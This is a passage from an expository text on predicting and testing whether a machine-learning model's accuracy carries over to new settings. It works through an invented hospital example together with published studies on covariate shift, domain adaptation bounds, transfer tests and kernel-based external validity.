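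Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give a general version that works with any number of inputs. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let X be a patient's inputs, and let S be 1 in the original context and 0 in the new one. The expected loss in the new context is

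E[ E[L | X, S = 1] | S = 0 ].

The inner average is the loss for patients with inputs X in the original context. The outer one averages these losses over the patients in the new context.

Researchers can also get this answer by weighting each of A's test patients. A surgical patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, because surgical patients are rarer at B, and a medical patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The model's 630 correct predictions for surgical patients then count as 360, and its 210 for medical patients count as 420, which makes 780 out of 1,000. When there are too many inputs to sort patients into groups, researchers can estimate the weights with a membership model, because each weight is proportional to the odds that a patient with those inputs belongs to B rather than A.

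The formula assumes that there is no relation shift and that every kind of patient in the new context can also occur in the original data. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the same two assumptions ("covariate shift" is the usual name for input shift on its own). The model can be badly wrong about how long some kinds of patient stay, as long as it is equally wrong about them in both contexts.

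On some metrics, a model can perform differently in two contexts for the same kind of patient, even if that kind of patient has the same average outcome in both. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital and is scored by mean squared error. For one type of patient it predicts five days, which is their average stay at both hospitals. If the standard deviation of their stays is one day at the first hospital and two days at the second, the mean squared error for these patients is 1 at the first and 4 at the second.

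### Which conditions to list

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a prediction error modifier if the size of a model's errors varies with it. Ward type is a prediction error modifier for hospital A's model, which is wrong about 10% of surgical patients and 30% of medical patients. If the model were right about 84% of both groups, the forecast would be 0.84 for any mix of patients. A difference between two contexts changes the forecast only if it involves a prediction error modifier. The change can be an improvement, for example to 0.86 at a hospital where 80% of patients are surgical.

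The developers can also use the formula to check the range of hospitals they decided to cover, from 30% to 80% surgical patients. The forecast is lowest at 30%, where it is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76, so the whole range is consistent with the claim of at least 0.75, though only narrowly. The forecast falls to 0.75 when 25% of patients have surgery.

Now suppose that another invented hospital, F, asks for the model. Only 10% of its patients have surgery, so the original claim doesn't cover it, but the developers would like to extend the claim. The forecast is

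0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72.

This expected accuracy is below 0.75, so hospital A's own results count against the extended claim before anyone tests the model at F. They don't refute it, because the accuracy of 0.70 for medical patients is an estimate from only 300 people, and the resulting 95% range for the expected accuracy at F, about 0.67 to 0.77, includes 0.75. But the developers have no evidence for extending the claim, and a hospital that installed the model because of the 0.84 would be ignoring the same test's result for medical patients.

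### How uncertain the forecast is

The forecast for hospital B has two sources of sampling error. The accuracies from A are estimates, and a test at B would also include a limited number of patients. If B tests 1,000 patients, the gap between the forecast and the observed score has a standard error of about

√(0.4² × 0.90 × 0.10/700 + 0.6² × 0.70 × 0.30/300 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) ≈ 0.021.

The first two terms come from A's surgical and medical patients, and the third comes from the test at B. If the assumptions hold, the observed score should fall between about 0.74 and 0.82 with 95% probability. Testing more patients at B would shrink only the third term. Even with an unlimited number, the range would be about 0.75 to 0.81, mainly because A tested so few medical patients and their results now get most of the weight.

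The developers should also write down a forecast for each group:

| Patients tested | Forecast | 95% range for the observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 surgical patients at B | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 600 medical patients at B | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| All 1,000 patients at B | 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| 1,000 patients at F | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

An overall forecast can be right by accident. If the model were correct for 75% of surgical patients and 80% of medical patients at B, its overall accuracy would match the forecast of 0.78, even though both group forecasts would be wrong.

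A few influential cases can also make a forecast fragile. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of small loans in seven countries in which removing less than 1% of the data could change the conclusions about average effects. Hospital A's forecast passes this check, because removing the ten patients who raise it most (1% of the test set) lowers it by only 0.006.

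All the ranges in the table allow only for sampling error. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, which repeat an analysis on different parts or resamples of the same data, have the same limitation. Broderick and colleagues point out that these methods assume new data come from essentially the same distribution as the old. A forecast for another context should also allow for differences that nobody has listed.

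They describe *The Economist*'s forecast for the 2020 US presidential election, which allowed for the possibility that polls in many states would be wrong in the same direction. The polls were off by about 2.5 percentage points, and Joe Biden did worse than predicted in almost every state. Even so, the popular and electoral vote margins fell within the 90% forecast intervals, because the model had allowed for an error of that size without predicting its direction.

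Suppose that accuracy typically varies by 3 percentage points between hospitals with the same patient mix. The standard error then rises from 0.021 to √(0.021² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.037, and the range for hospital B widens to about 0.71 to 0.85. The developers can't learn how much variation to allow for from hospital A alone. They would need results from several hospitals, or they could at least practise by using one year's results at A to forecast the next year's, as the election forecasters practised on the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016.

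They found mistakes after publishing their forecast, and released an improved model with a correction note. Forecasters can revise a published forecast, but others can see what they changed and whether they did so before the result was known.

### A guarantee that allows for relation shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive an upper limit on a model's error in a new context without assuming that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same. Let H be the class of models that training can choose from. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

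ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′) + λ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the model's error in the new context, and ε_S(h) is its error in the original one. At hospital A, ε_S(h) is about 0.16.
- ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) measures input shift. For any two models in H, we can count how often they disagree in each context. This term is the largest difference between the two rates for any pair of models, estimated from samples of cases without outcomes, U_S and U_T.
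- The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. Each sample contains m′ cases, and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of complexity: the largest number of cases that models in H can label in every possible way.
- λ is the lowest total error, in the original context plus the new one, that any single model in H can achieve.

Relation shift affects the last term, λ. If surgical patients leave early at one hospital and stay on at the other, and nothing in their records distinguishes them, no single model can do well at both and λ is large. Because λ is the lowest possible total, ε_T(h) is at least λ − ε_S(h). If λ were 0.60, hospital A's model would be wrong about at least 44% of patients at B. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) similarly warns that if this joint error is too large, a classifier trained in the original context can never be approximately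 correct in the new one.

λ includes the best shared model's error in the new context, so nobody can estimate it without outcomes from there. Two versions of hospital B, for example, could have identical patients and admission records. In the first, patients stay as long as similar patients at A. In the second, every patient who would have left early stays on, and vice versa. Anything the developers calculate from the inputs would be the same for both versions, but λ would differ. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled data from the new context to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

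### Why the guarantee is so much weaker than the forecast

Suppose hospitals A and B differ only in their mix of wards. The second term is then at most the total variation distance between them, which is 0.30. If we ignore sampling error and set λ to zero, the error at B is at most 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46, so the accuracy is at least 0.54, compared with the forecast of 0.78.

The same figure of 0.54 follows directly from the absence of relation shift. To turn A's mix into B's, 30 of every 100 patients have to change from surgical to medical. In the worst case, the model would go from right to wrong on all 30, and its accuracy would fall by 0.30, to 0.54. But the developers know that the model is right about 90% of surgical patients and 70% of medical patients, so they can calculate that the fall is only 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The bound is loose because it does not use the accuracy for each group.

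The guaranteed accuracy of 0.54 assumes that λ is zero, which requires a model that makes no mistakes at either hospital. If the records contain too little information for any model to beat A's accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, λ is 0.16 + 0.22 = 0.38, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 0.16. The square-root term raises the limit on the error further. For the simplest class, rules that use only the type of ward, d is 2. With 1,000 patients from each hospital and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.74, which takes the limit above 1.

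An earlier theorem in the same paper uses twice the total variation distance, which would reduce the guarantee from 0.54 to 0.24. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that bounds of this type are very loose because the distance ignores which models are under consideration. It adds that nobody can estimate the distance from a finite sample if the distributions can take any form, which is an obstacle when the data are hundreds of entries in a medical record rather than two types of ward.

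The bound can still help rank possible sources of data. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of products such as books and electronics to judge whether a review was positive or negative, then tested them on reviews of clothing. The classifiers made more errors when their training reviews were easier to distinguish from clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound was useless as a limit on the error. The team assumed that λ was negligible, which is reasonable for reviews because people praise books and shirts in much the same words. That assumption is harder to justify for a hospital's discharge arrangements. All the review tests used clothing as the new context, so they are weak evidence that the ranking would be right for other products.

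### Conditions missing from the list

The forecast for hospital B is only as good as the list of conditions. Suppose that 200 of A's 300 medical patients were under 75, and the model was right about 160 of them, while it was right about only 50 of the 100 older ones. Its accuracy for medical patients was therefore 0.80 for the younger group, 0.50 for the older group and 0.70 overall. If half of B's medical patients are 75 or over, the accuracy for medical patients there will be 0.65, and the overall accuracy will be

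0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75.

The developers could have predicted this by including age among the groups. But choosing the groups raises the reference class problem again, and an accuracy of 0.50 estimated from only 100 patients has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The developers can use hospital A's own data to look for variables like age that affect the model's accuracy, because its patients vary in age. Conditions that never varied at A are harder to identify. Every patient there had the same discharge arrangements, so the developers can't tell from A's records whether those arrangements affect accuracy.

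### Patients unlike any in the original data

The formula also fails when the new context contains a group that the original one lacked. Suppose that 10% of B's patients were on a maternity ward and A had no such ward. The other 90% have the same mix of surgical and medical patients as before, so they contribute 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70 to the overall accuracy. The maternity patients could add anything from 0 to 0.10. The developers could therefore predict only that the accuracy would be between about 0.70 and 0.80, and the claim would be true only if the model was right about at least 48% of maternity patients.

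A model will usually produce predictions for such patients anyway, so the gap is easy to miss. Fitting a smooth curve to the model's errors at A and extending it to new kinds of patient would give a single error estimate, but one based on the curve and not on any observed maternity patient.

Data from several hospitals can help. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines several studies to estimate a model's performance in a target population, and each kind of patient only has to occur in at least one of them. A third hospital's maternity ward could therefore fill the gap, provided that its patients resemble B's. But using more sites still requires assumptions. Broderick and colleagues note that even seven loan programmes in seven countries support a decision about a new place only if they cover the relevant aspects of the wider range of contexts. The programmes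 also all took place in the past, while the decision concerns the future.

### How much relation shift the forecast can tolerate

Without outcomes from B, the developers can't test the assumption that there is no relation shift, but they can calculate how much the forecast would change if the assumption were false.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, provide a method. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they assume that

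odds of the outcome in the new context = e^η × odds in the original context

for every kind of patient. If η is zero, there is no relation shift. Because the data can't determine η, researchers calculate the forecast for a range of values.

A cruder model with the same accuracies as hospital A's keeps the arithmetic simple. It predicts a short stay for every surgical patient and a long stay for every medical patient. At A, 10% of surgical patients and 70% of medical patients stay long, so the model is right for 90% of surgical patients and 70% of medical patients. If the odds of a long stay in each group are twice as high at B, the shares of patients who stay long rise to 18% and 82%. If the odds are half as high, the shares fall to 5% and 54%.

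| Odds of a long stay at B, compared with A | Long stays at B | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 34% | 0.70 |
| The same | 46% | 0.78 |
| Double | 57% | 0.82 |

Most of B's patients are medical, and the model predicts long stays for all medical patients, so its accuracy would rise if stays were longer and fall below 0.75 if they were shorter. The developers should therefore worry more about a hospital that discharges patients faster than A does.

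Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for η by asking how common the outcome could be in the new context. If managers at B are sure that between 34% and 57% of their patients stay more than five days, the forecast ranges from 0.70 to 0.82, before allowing for sampling error.

The method assumes that the odds change by the same factor for every kind of patient, but discharge arrangements may affect some kinds differently. Suppose B has no rehabilitation places for surgical patients but sends medical patients home quickly, so that 25% of surgical patients and 60% of medical patients stay long. The overall share of long stays is still 46%, the same as it would be without any relation shift, but the crude model's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.66. Separate figures for the two types of ward would reveal the problem, but B's overall share would not.

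## Running the transfer test

Hospital A's developers have a claim, a list of conditions and a forecast. Hospital B can run the model in silent mode on its next 1,000 patients and count the correct predictions. Before the test starts, the testers have to decide how many hospitals they need and which ones to include, which patients to keep out of training, and what counts as the same result.

### Choosing contexts before seeing results

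Suppose the developers test the model at five comparable hospitals and report only the best score. If accuracy across such hospitals averages 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the five scores will average about 0.81. Selective reporting like this can happen without dishonesty. A team may sincerely decide after a poor result that the hospital's records were too messy for a fair test, but it would probably not have looked for faults in them after a good result.

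The testers can prevent this by naming the hospitals in advance and reporting every result. Drawing the hospitals at random from all those that meet the conditions gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average accuracy across that group. Hospitals that volunteer may keep better records than the rest, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Holding out whole contexts

To measure a model's accuracy at a new hospital, the testers have to leave out every patient from one hospital during training and then test on that hospital. If they instead pool the patients from several hospitals and hold out a random fifth for testing, the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Suppose hospital B discharges people slowly and something in the records reveals the hospital. The model can then learn this pattern from B's training patients and use it on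 B's test patients, which it couldn't do at a new hospital.

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) compares both kinds of test on the same data. The team used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a trial, and 1,513 patients had the necessary data. One trial enrolled teenagers, another enrolled older adults, a third enrolled adults in a first episode, and the other two enrolled adults with chronic illness. All five used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start. The team had preregistered the design in 2016.

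For each trial, they fitted an elastic net, a type of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, to 217 predictors. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5.

| Where the test patients came from | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
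|---|---|---|---|
| The training data itself | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The models were accurate within a trial only when the team tested them on the patients used to train them. Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred when the team tested them on held-out patients from the same trial, before any change of context. Moving to another trial accounted for the remaining 0.06, which was enough to leave most results indistinguishable from guessing. Training on four trials together did not help.

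The 20 pairs of trials also show why testers should choose contexts in advance. Only three pairs beat chance, all among the trials of adults, and a team that had tried only one of those three would have reported a success. The three pairs did not consistently beat chance under other definitions of a good outcome.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, or that the trials may not have collected the right information. They also suggest that outcomes may depend on details such as recruitment procedures, which never vary within a trial, just as discharge arrangements never varied at hospital A.

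### Later work on schizophrenia

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, that too many predictors could explain the failure even if the trials did not differ. Uninformative predictors give a model more chances to fit chance patterns in the training data, which makes it worse on new patients.

To test this, they pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials and drew training and test patients from the pool at random, in about the same numbers as in the 2024 study, so that both groups came from the same mixture of trials. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo), an elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When the team added 184 simulated predictors that contained no information, for a total of 217, the average fell to 0.54, the same as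 the 2024 study had found for left-out trials. In a similar experiment, the accuracy of a random forest, another type of model, fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

The reply shows that excess predictors would have been enough to cause the failure, but not that they did. Hieronymus and colleagues concede that differences between trials may have contributed, but they have better evidence that such differences need not prevent transfer. They trained a combination of five types of model on 4,384 patients, using the 33 predictors. It scored 0.63 on other patients from the same 18 trials and 0.68 on patients from three trials not used in training. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results were within the range they expected from random splits.

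The three unseen trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, so they may have been easier to predict. The models may also have relied on something trivial, such as how close a patient already was to the cut-off for remission. The team judged even 0.68 to be far from clinically useful.

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, tested transfer between 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. They trained a model on each group and tested it on the other. In predicting remission after three months, the model trained on people with established schizophrenia had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% on held-out patients from its own group and 63.5% on the first-episode group. The model trained on first-episode patients scored 62.4% on its own group and 65.7% on the group with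 established schizophrenia.

The same study also shows that the result of a transfer test can depend on the choice of outcome. When the models predicted the percentage change in symptoms instead of remission, the correlation between predicted and actual values in the other group was only 0.20 in one direction and 0.14 in the other. Coutts and colleagues had preregistered their protocol and reported four outcomes. A team that chose its outcome after seeing the results could have reported either success or failure with the same patients.

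Transfer can also succeed outside drug trials. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* describes models built from the routine records of 6,452 patients at three Dutch organisations. Their AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.80 at the organisation that supplied the training data and at the other two. The 2024 study still shows that a score from one trial can mislead, but it is not good evidence that predictions of psychiatric outcomes can't carry over.

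### Keeping the test in the future

If a result has to hold next year, every training year must come before the test year. Holding out whole years is not enough, because a researcher who trains on 2019 and 2021 and tests on 2020 has used information that nobody had in 2020.

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi's *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compares these ways of splitting the data in an audit of maize field trials. It examines explanations of a model rather than its predictions. The trials recorded the yield of many maize hybrids in about 270 environments, each of which is one location in one year. An explanation consists of 16 weights, each for a different condition, such as heat during flowering or water in the soil. A positive weight means that the condition goes with a higher value of the quantity being explained, and a negative weight with a lower one.

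The researchers explained both the average yield in an environment and how strongly yield there depended on the hybrids' genes. They then compared the weights from earlier years with those from the following year by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if exactly opposed.

The explanations for average yield carried over well. Their median similarity was 0.83 over the test years 2019 to 2023, and the lowest value was 0.74. For the effect of genes, the median was only 0.30, with a range from 0.01 in 2020 to 0.82 in 2019. A researcher who tested on a single year could have concluded either that the genetic explanation carries over, using 2019, or that it doesn't, using 2020.

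Noisy estimates alone do not account for the poor results, because the genetic explanation was reproducible within a single context. When the researchers resampled the data from one context and recomputed the explanation, the versions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.95. From one year to the next between 2020 and 2023, the similarities were only 0.01 to 0.36, so the explanation mostly did not carry over.

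A random split would have hidden much of this. When the researchers divided the environments at random, ignoring the year, the median similarity for the genetic explanation rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The median for average yield fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79, so a random split doesn't always make a result look better.

Before the 2024 evaluation, the researchers predicted a similarity of 0.831 for average yield, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942. The observed similarity was 0.811. The interval was wide enough to include most of the earlier values, so this success only modestly supports their method. They also predicted the signs of all 16 weights and were right about 14. They made no numerical forecast for the genetic explanation because its past values had varied too much. Its similarity in 2024 was 0.27.

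Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi also found that the finer explanation did carry over for grain moisture, where the median similarity was 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the effect of genes. The audit covers only one crop and six test years, and it can't show why the yield explanations changed. Weather, refitting the model and estimation error are all possible causes.

### How many contexts are enough

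The maize evaluation for 2024 used 9,486 observations from only 22 environments. Adding more plots in the same field doesn't show how much fields differ.

A calculation for hospital A's model shows how much this matters. Suppose again that expected accuracy averages 0.78 and varies between comparable hospitals with a standard deviation of s = 0.03. If the developers test n patients at each of m randomly chosen hospitals, the average score has a standard error of

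√((s² + 0.78 × 0.22/n)/m).

The error is 0.031 with 4,000 patients at one hospital and 0.016 with 1,000 patients at each of four hospitals. Spreading the same number of patients over four hospitals almost halves the error.

The developers' claim is about every comparable hospital, not the average across them, so it needs a different calculation. One clear failure refutes the claim, but it takes many passes to support it. If the model fails at one comparable hospital in five, tests at m randomly chosen hospitals will all pass with probability 0.8ᵐ. It takes 14 hospitals to bring this probability below 5%, or 29 if the model fails at one hospital in ten. These figures assume that each test gives the correct result, which is optimistic.

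A pass at hospital B alone would therefore do little to establish the claim. The developers would need to test the model at far more hospitals to show that failures are rare, and at every hospital to prove that there are none.

### Equal scores, equal rankings or equal conclusions

If testers don't decide beforehand what counts as the same result, they can later choose whichever definition fits the data. With the recreated ImageNet test set, for example, one team could report a failure because the models' scores fell, while another could report a success because the models' ranking held.

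Hospital A claims that the expected accuracy at B is at least 0.75, but the test can only estimate that accuracy. With 1,000 patients, the whole 95% interval would fall below 0.75 if the measured accuracy were below about 0.72, and above 0.75 if it were above about 0.78. A result in between would not settle the claim. Even if the forecast of 0.78 is exactly right, there is about a 40% chance of an unclear result. Testing about 2,100 patients would reduce that chance to 10%.

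When a paper claims that one method beats another, testers must run both methods in each new context to see whether the ranking holds. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) did this for 11 published methods of differentially private learning, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one training example. These methods usually cap each example's influence on the model and add random noise during training, which tends to make the model less accurate. The papers behind all 11 methods claimed the best results so far.

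With the original settings, the team got results consistent with those published for all 11 methods. They then changed the dataset or the network, using images that ranged from handwritten digits to satellite photographs and skin lesions. Only seven methods fully achieved their claimed improvements in the new settings, and re-running the original experiments alone would not have revealed the other four's shortfall.

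Seven of the 11 methods carried over, but 11 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the methods were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that carry over would run from about 31% to 89%. The sample was not random, because Bao and Bindschaedler chose prominent methods that were easy to implement and worked on images.

For some of the methods that disappointed, the team found that the papers reported only one training run, covered a narrow set of tasks, or included no test of which part of the method produced the gain. Relying on a single run is especially risky because the privacy noise adds to the usual variation. The team trained networks with 500 random seeds, with and without the noise, and the results often varied more with it. In one example, the spread was 5.57 percentage points with the noise and 3.61 without it. A researcher could make a method look better just by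 choosing a lucky seed.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the effect size d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation between runs. Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb is that about 16/d² runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement of two standard deviations therefore takes about four runs, while detecting one of half a standard deviation takes about 64. The team used three runs per setting, partly because private training is slow. It could pair results across datasets to gain power, but three runs on a single dataset would reliably detect only very large improvements. Even 64 runs on one dataset would not show that a method also does better on another.

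A conclusion can be harder to compare than a score or ranking. In the maize audit, the explanation of average yield for 2024 had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the earlier one, but only three of the five most important conditions were the same. A farmer who wanted to know roughly which conditions help or harm yield could call this a success, but one who used the earlier explanation to choose five conditions to measure would have picked two that were not in the top five for 2024.

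### Kernel external validity

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, propose a way to handle the number of contexts and the meaning of sameness together. They define a study as externally valid if another study of the same size, under comparable conditions, would probably give similar results. Their method makes each part of this definition precise:

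1. The researchers list the factors that could affect the result and divide them into fixed and random ones. The claim holds the fixed factors constant and generalises over the random ones. In a comparison of language models on chess puzzles, for instance, the number of worked examples in the prompt could be fixed and the position of the pieces random.
2. Each experiment draws the random factors independently and produces a result, such as a ranking of the models on one position. A study consists of n such experiments.
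3. The researchers choose a kernel, which here measures how alike two results are. It should ignore differences that don't matter to the research question.
4. They choose a tolerance ε and compare the results of two studies by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the same distance as for the patients of two hospitals.
5. The kernel external validity is the probability that two independent studies of n experiments each have an MMD of at most ε. The study is valid at level α if this probability is at least α.

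The choice of kernel determines which changes count. Suppose one experiment ranks three methods in the order X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y. With the settings that Matteucci and Neumann use, their three kernels for rankings give these values:

| Kernel | Research question | Likeness of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Does method X keep its position? | 1 |
| Jaccard | Is the best method the same? | 1 |
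| Mallows | Does the whole order stay the same? | 0.72 |

The Mallows value is e^(−1/3), because the two rankings order one of the three pairs of methods differently. If the only question is which method is best, the two experiments give the same answer. Choosing the kernel before the study prevents researchers from switching to an easier question when the order changes.

### The number of experiments

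Let k̄ be the average likeness of the results of two independent experiments, on a scale where identical results score 1. If every experiment gives the same result, k̄ is 1. For two studies of n experiments each, the average squared MMD is 2(1 − k̄)/n. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that can't be negative exceeds a given multiple of its average. It implies that

P(MMD > ε) ≤ 2(1 − k̄)/(nε²).

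The study is valid at level α if the right-hand side is at most 1 − α, which gives

n ≥ 2(1 − k̄)/((1 − α)ε²).

For k̄ = 0.8, α = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, this is 2 × 0.2/(0.05 × 0.25) = 32 experiments. Halving the tolerance ε to 0.25 would quadruple the number to 128.

The bound guarantees that 32 experiments are enough, but fewer may do. Suppose one of two methods wins on about 89% of datasets, without ties. Two randomly chosen datasets then have the same winner with probability 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80, so k̄ is 0.8 with the Jaccard kernel. The MMD is √2 times the difference between the two studies' shares of wins, so a tolerance of 0.5 allows these shares to differ by up to 35 percentage points. By exact calculation, two studies with six datasets each agree within this tolerance about 98% of the time.

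The example also shows how permissive a tolerance of 0.5 can be. If the method won on 80% of datasets in one study and 46% in the other, the two results would count as consistent, even though a different method would usually win in each study.

Researchers can get a closer estimate than the bound gives, because Matteucci and Neumann prove that in large studies the quantiles of the MMD shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of experiments. For example, if 95% of pairs of ten-experiment studies are within 0.5 of each other, it should take about 40 experiments per study to bring 95% of pairs within 0.25. Researchers can therefore run a small study, resample its results to estimate how far apart pairs of studies would be at various sizes, and extrapolate to the size they need. If they need more experiments than they have, they run more and estimate again.

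The two researchers simulated this procedure with an existing comparison of encoders, which turn categories such as job titles into numbers that a model can use. They added ten datasets at a time and used a tolerance of about 0.31 for the whole ranking. After 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 were enough, so the procedure stopped. The estimates from 30 and 40 datasets were both 12. Based on all 40 results, two studies of 13 datasets would agree with probability 0.975, above the target of 0.95. This is not an independent check, because the 40 results include the first 20.

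### What the case studies found

In the full encoder study, Matteucci and Neumann compared 32 encoders. For each of 48 combinations of model type, tuning method and metric, they treated the dataset as random and asked whether the best encoders would stay the same on other datasets. For the median combination, about 15 datasets were enough for a 95% probability of agreement at a moderate tolerance. The number needed varied with the combination and the research question.

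Their second case was a large 2023 benchmark of language models, from which they kept 45 models and 24 combinations of task and number of worked examples. The random factor was the subtask. In some combinations, the probability of agreement was close to 1 however few subtasks a study included. This can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because the models tie and the ranking is the same each time. The results are then highly reproducible but give a buyer almost no information about which model is better.

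A high value also doesn't mean that a result holds in every context. Suppose two methods each win on half of all datasets, so that k̄ is 0.5. With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 80 experiments. Two studies of 80 datasets would very probably agree that neither method is consistently better. For any fixed tolerance above zero, every study becomes valid in this sense if it is large enough. The measure therefore suits claims about how results are distributed across contexts, but not hospital A's claim, which could be false even if two large surveys of hospitals gave identical results.

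Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge several other limits. Researchers must be able to draw the random factors independently, which rules out choosing the next experiment based on earlier results. In both case studies, they gave methods with missing results the worst rank and did not measure how much this affected the answer. They checked their estimates of the necessary size on only one artificial distribution of rankings.

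Their estimates also describe only the pool of datasets or subtasks in the original study. They extend to new ones only if the pool is representative, which the calculation can't establish. This is especially difficult when the new data come from the future, because a researcher can sample past maize seasons at random but can't sample next year's.

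## Reasoning backward: finding out what a pass or a failure shows

Suppose hospital B runs the model in silent mode on 1,000 patients and the model is correct for only 700 of them, an accuracy of 0.70. It is correct for 340 of the 400 surgical patients (0.85) and 360 of the 600 medical patients (0.60). The 95% interval for the overall accuracy is about 0.67 to 0.73, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from either the claimed minimum of 0.75 or the forecast of 0.78.

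That leaves four possible explanations, each with its own check:

| Explanation | Check | Sign that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was false | Test more patients at B and find out which groups the model gets wrong | The low accuracy recurs, and the other checks find nothing |
| The contexts were not similar | Compare B with the conditions that the developers wrote down before the test | B does not meet one of them |
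| The test was faulty | Run A's test patients through B's software, and compare a sample of B's data with the patients' files | The software does not return 0.84, or the data contain errors |
| The original score was never sound | Look for leakage in A's analysis, and score the model on new patients at A | The accuracy at A is also well below 0.84 |

A failure can have more than one cause. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives three reasons why models of chronic kidney disease failed on hospital data, where even the best had an AUC of only 0.579. First, 62.5% of patients in the original data had the disease, compared with 23.7% at the hospital. Second, the hospital did not routinely record seven of the 24 inputs, so the researchers filled them in with typical values from the original data, which carried no information about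 individual patients. Third, the original test was too easy, with a perfect AUC of 1.00 on 61 patients.

The researchers call the difference in disease prevalence the most direct cause of the badly calibrated probabilities. But that difference alone can't explain the low AUC. AUC measures how often the model scores a patient with the disease higher than one without it, so changing only the number of patients in each group would leave it the same. The missing inputs are a more plausible cause of the low AUC.

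### Splitting the drop into parts

The fall from 0.84 to 0.70 combines a change in the mix of patients with changes in the model's accuracy for each kind of patient. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this split as

E₁[L] − E₀[L] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

L is again the loss, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. E₀ is an average over patients in the original context, and E₁ is an average over patients in the new one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses in those two contexts for patients with given inputs. The first part of the sum is the effect of input shift, and the second is the effect of relation shift.

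At hospital B, the error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.30. With A's error rates and B's patients it would have been 0.22, so the change in mix accounts for 0.06. The other part is

0.4 × (0.15 − 0.10) + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.08.

The developers had predicted the 0.06, and the claim would have held if that had been the whole drop. They now have to explain the 0.08, of which 0.06 comes from medical patients.

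These shares depend on the order of the calculation. If we first lower the accuracies while keeping A's mix of patients, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065. Changing the mix then lowers it by another 0.075. Each share differs by 0.015 between the two orders because B has more of the patients for whom accuracy fell most, and this part of the drop requires both changes. Either order is valid, but testers should choose one in advance.

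The shares also depend on how finely the developers group the patients. The model was less accurate for older medical patients at A. If half of B's medical patients are 75 or over, their age alone lowers the overall accuracy by 0.03. The patient mix then accounts for 0.09 of the drop, and changes in accuracy within groups account for only 0.05. An apparent relation shift can therefore be an input shift in a variable that the developers left out.

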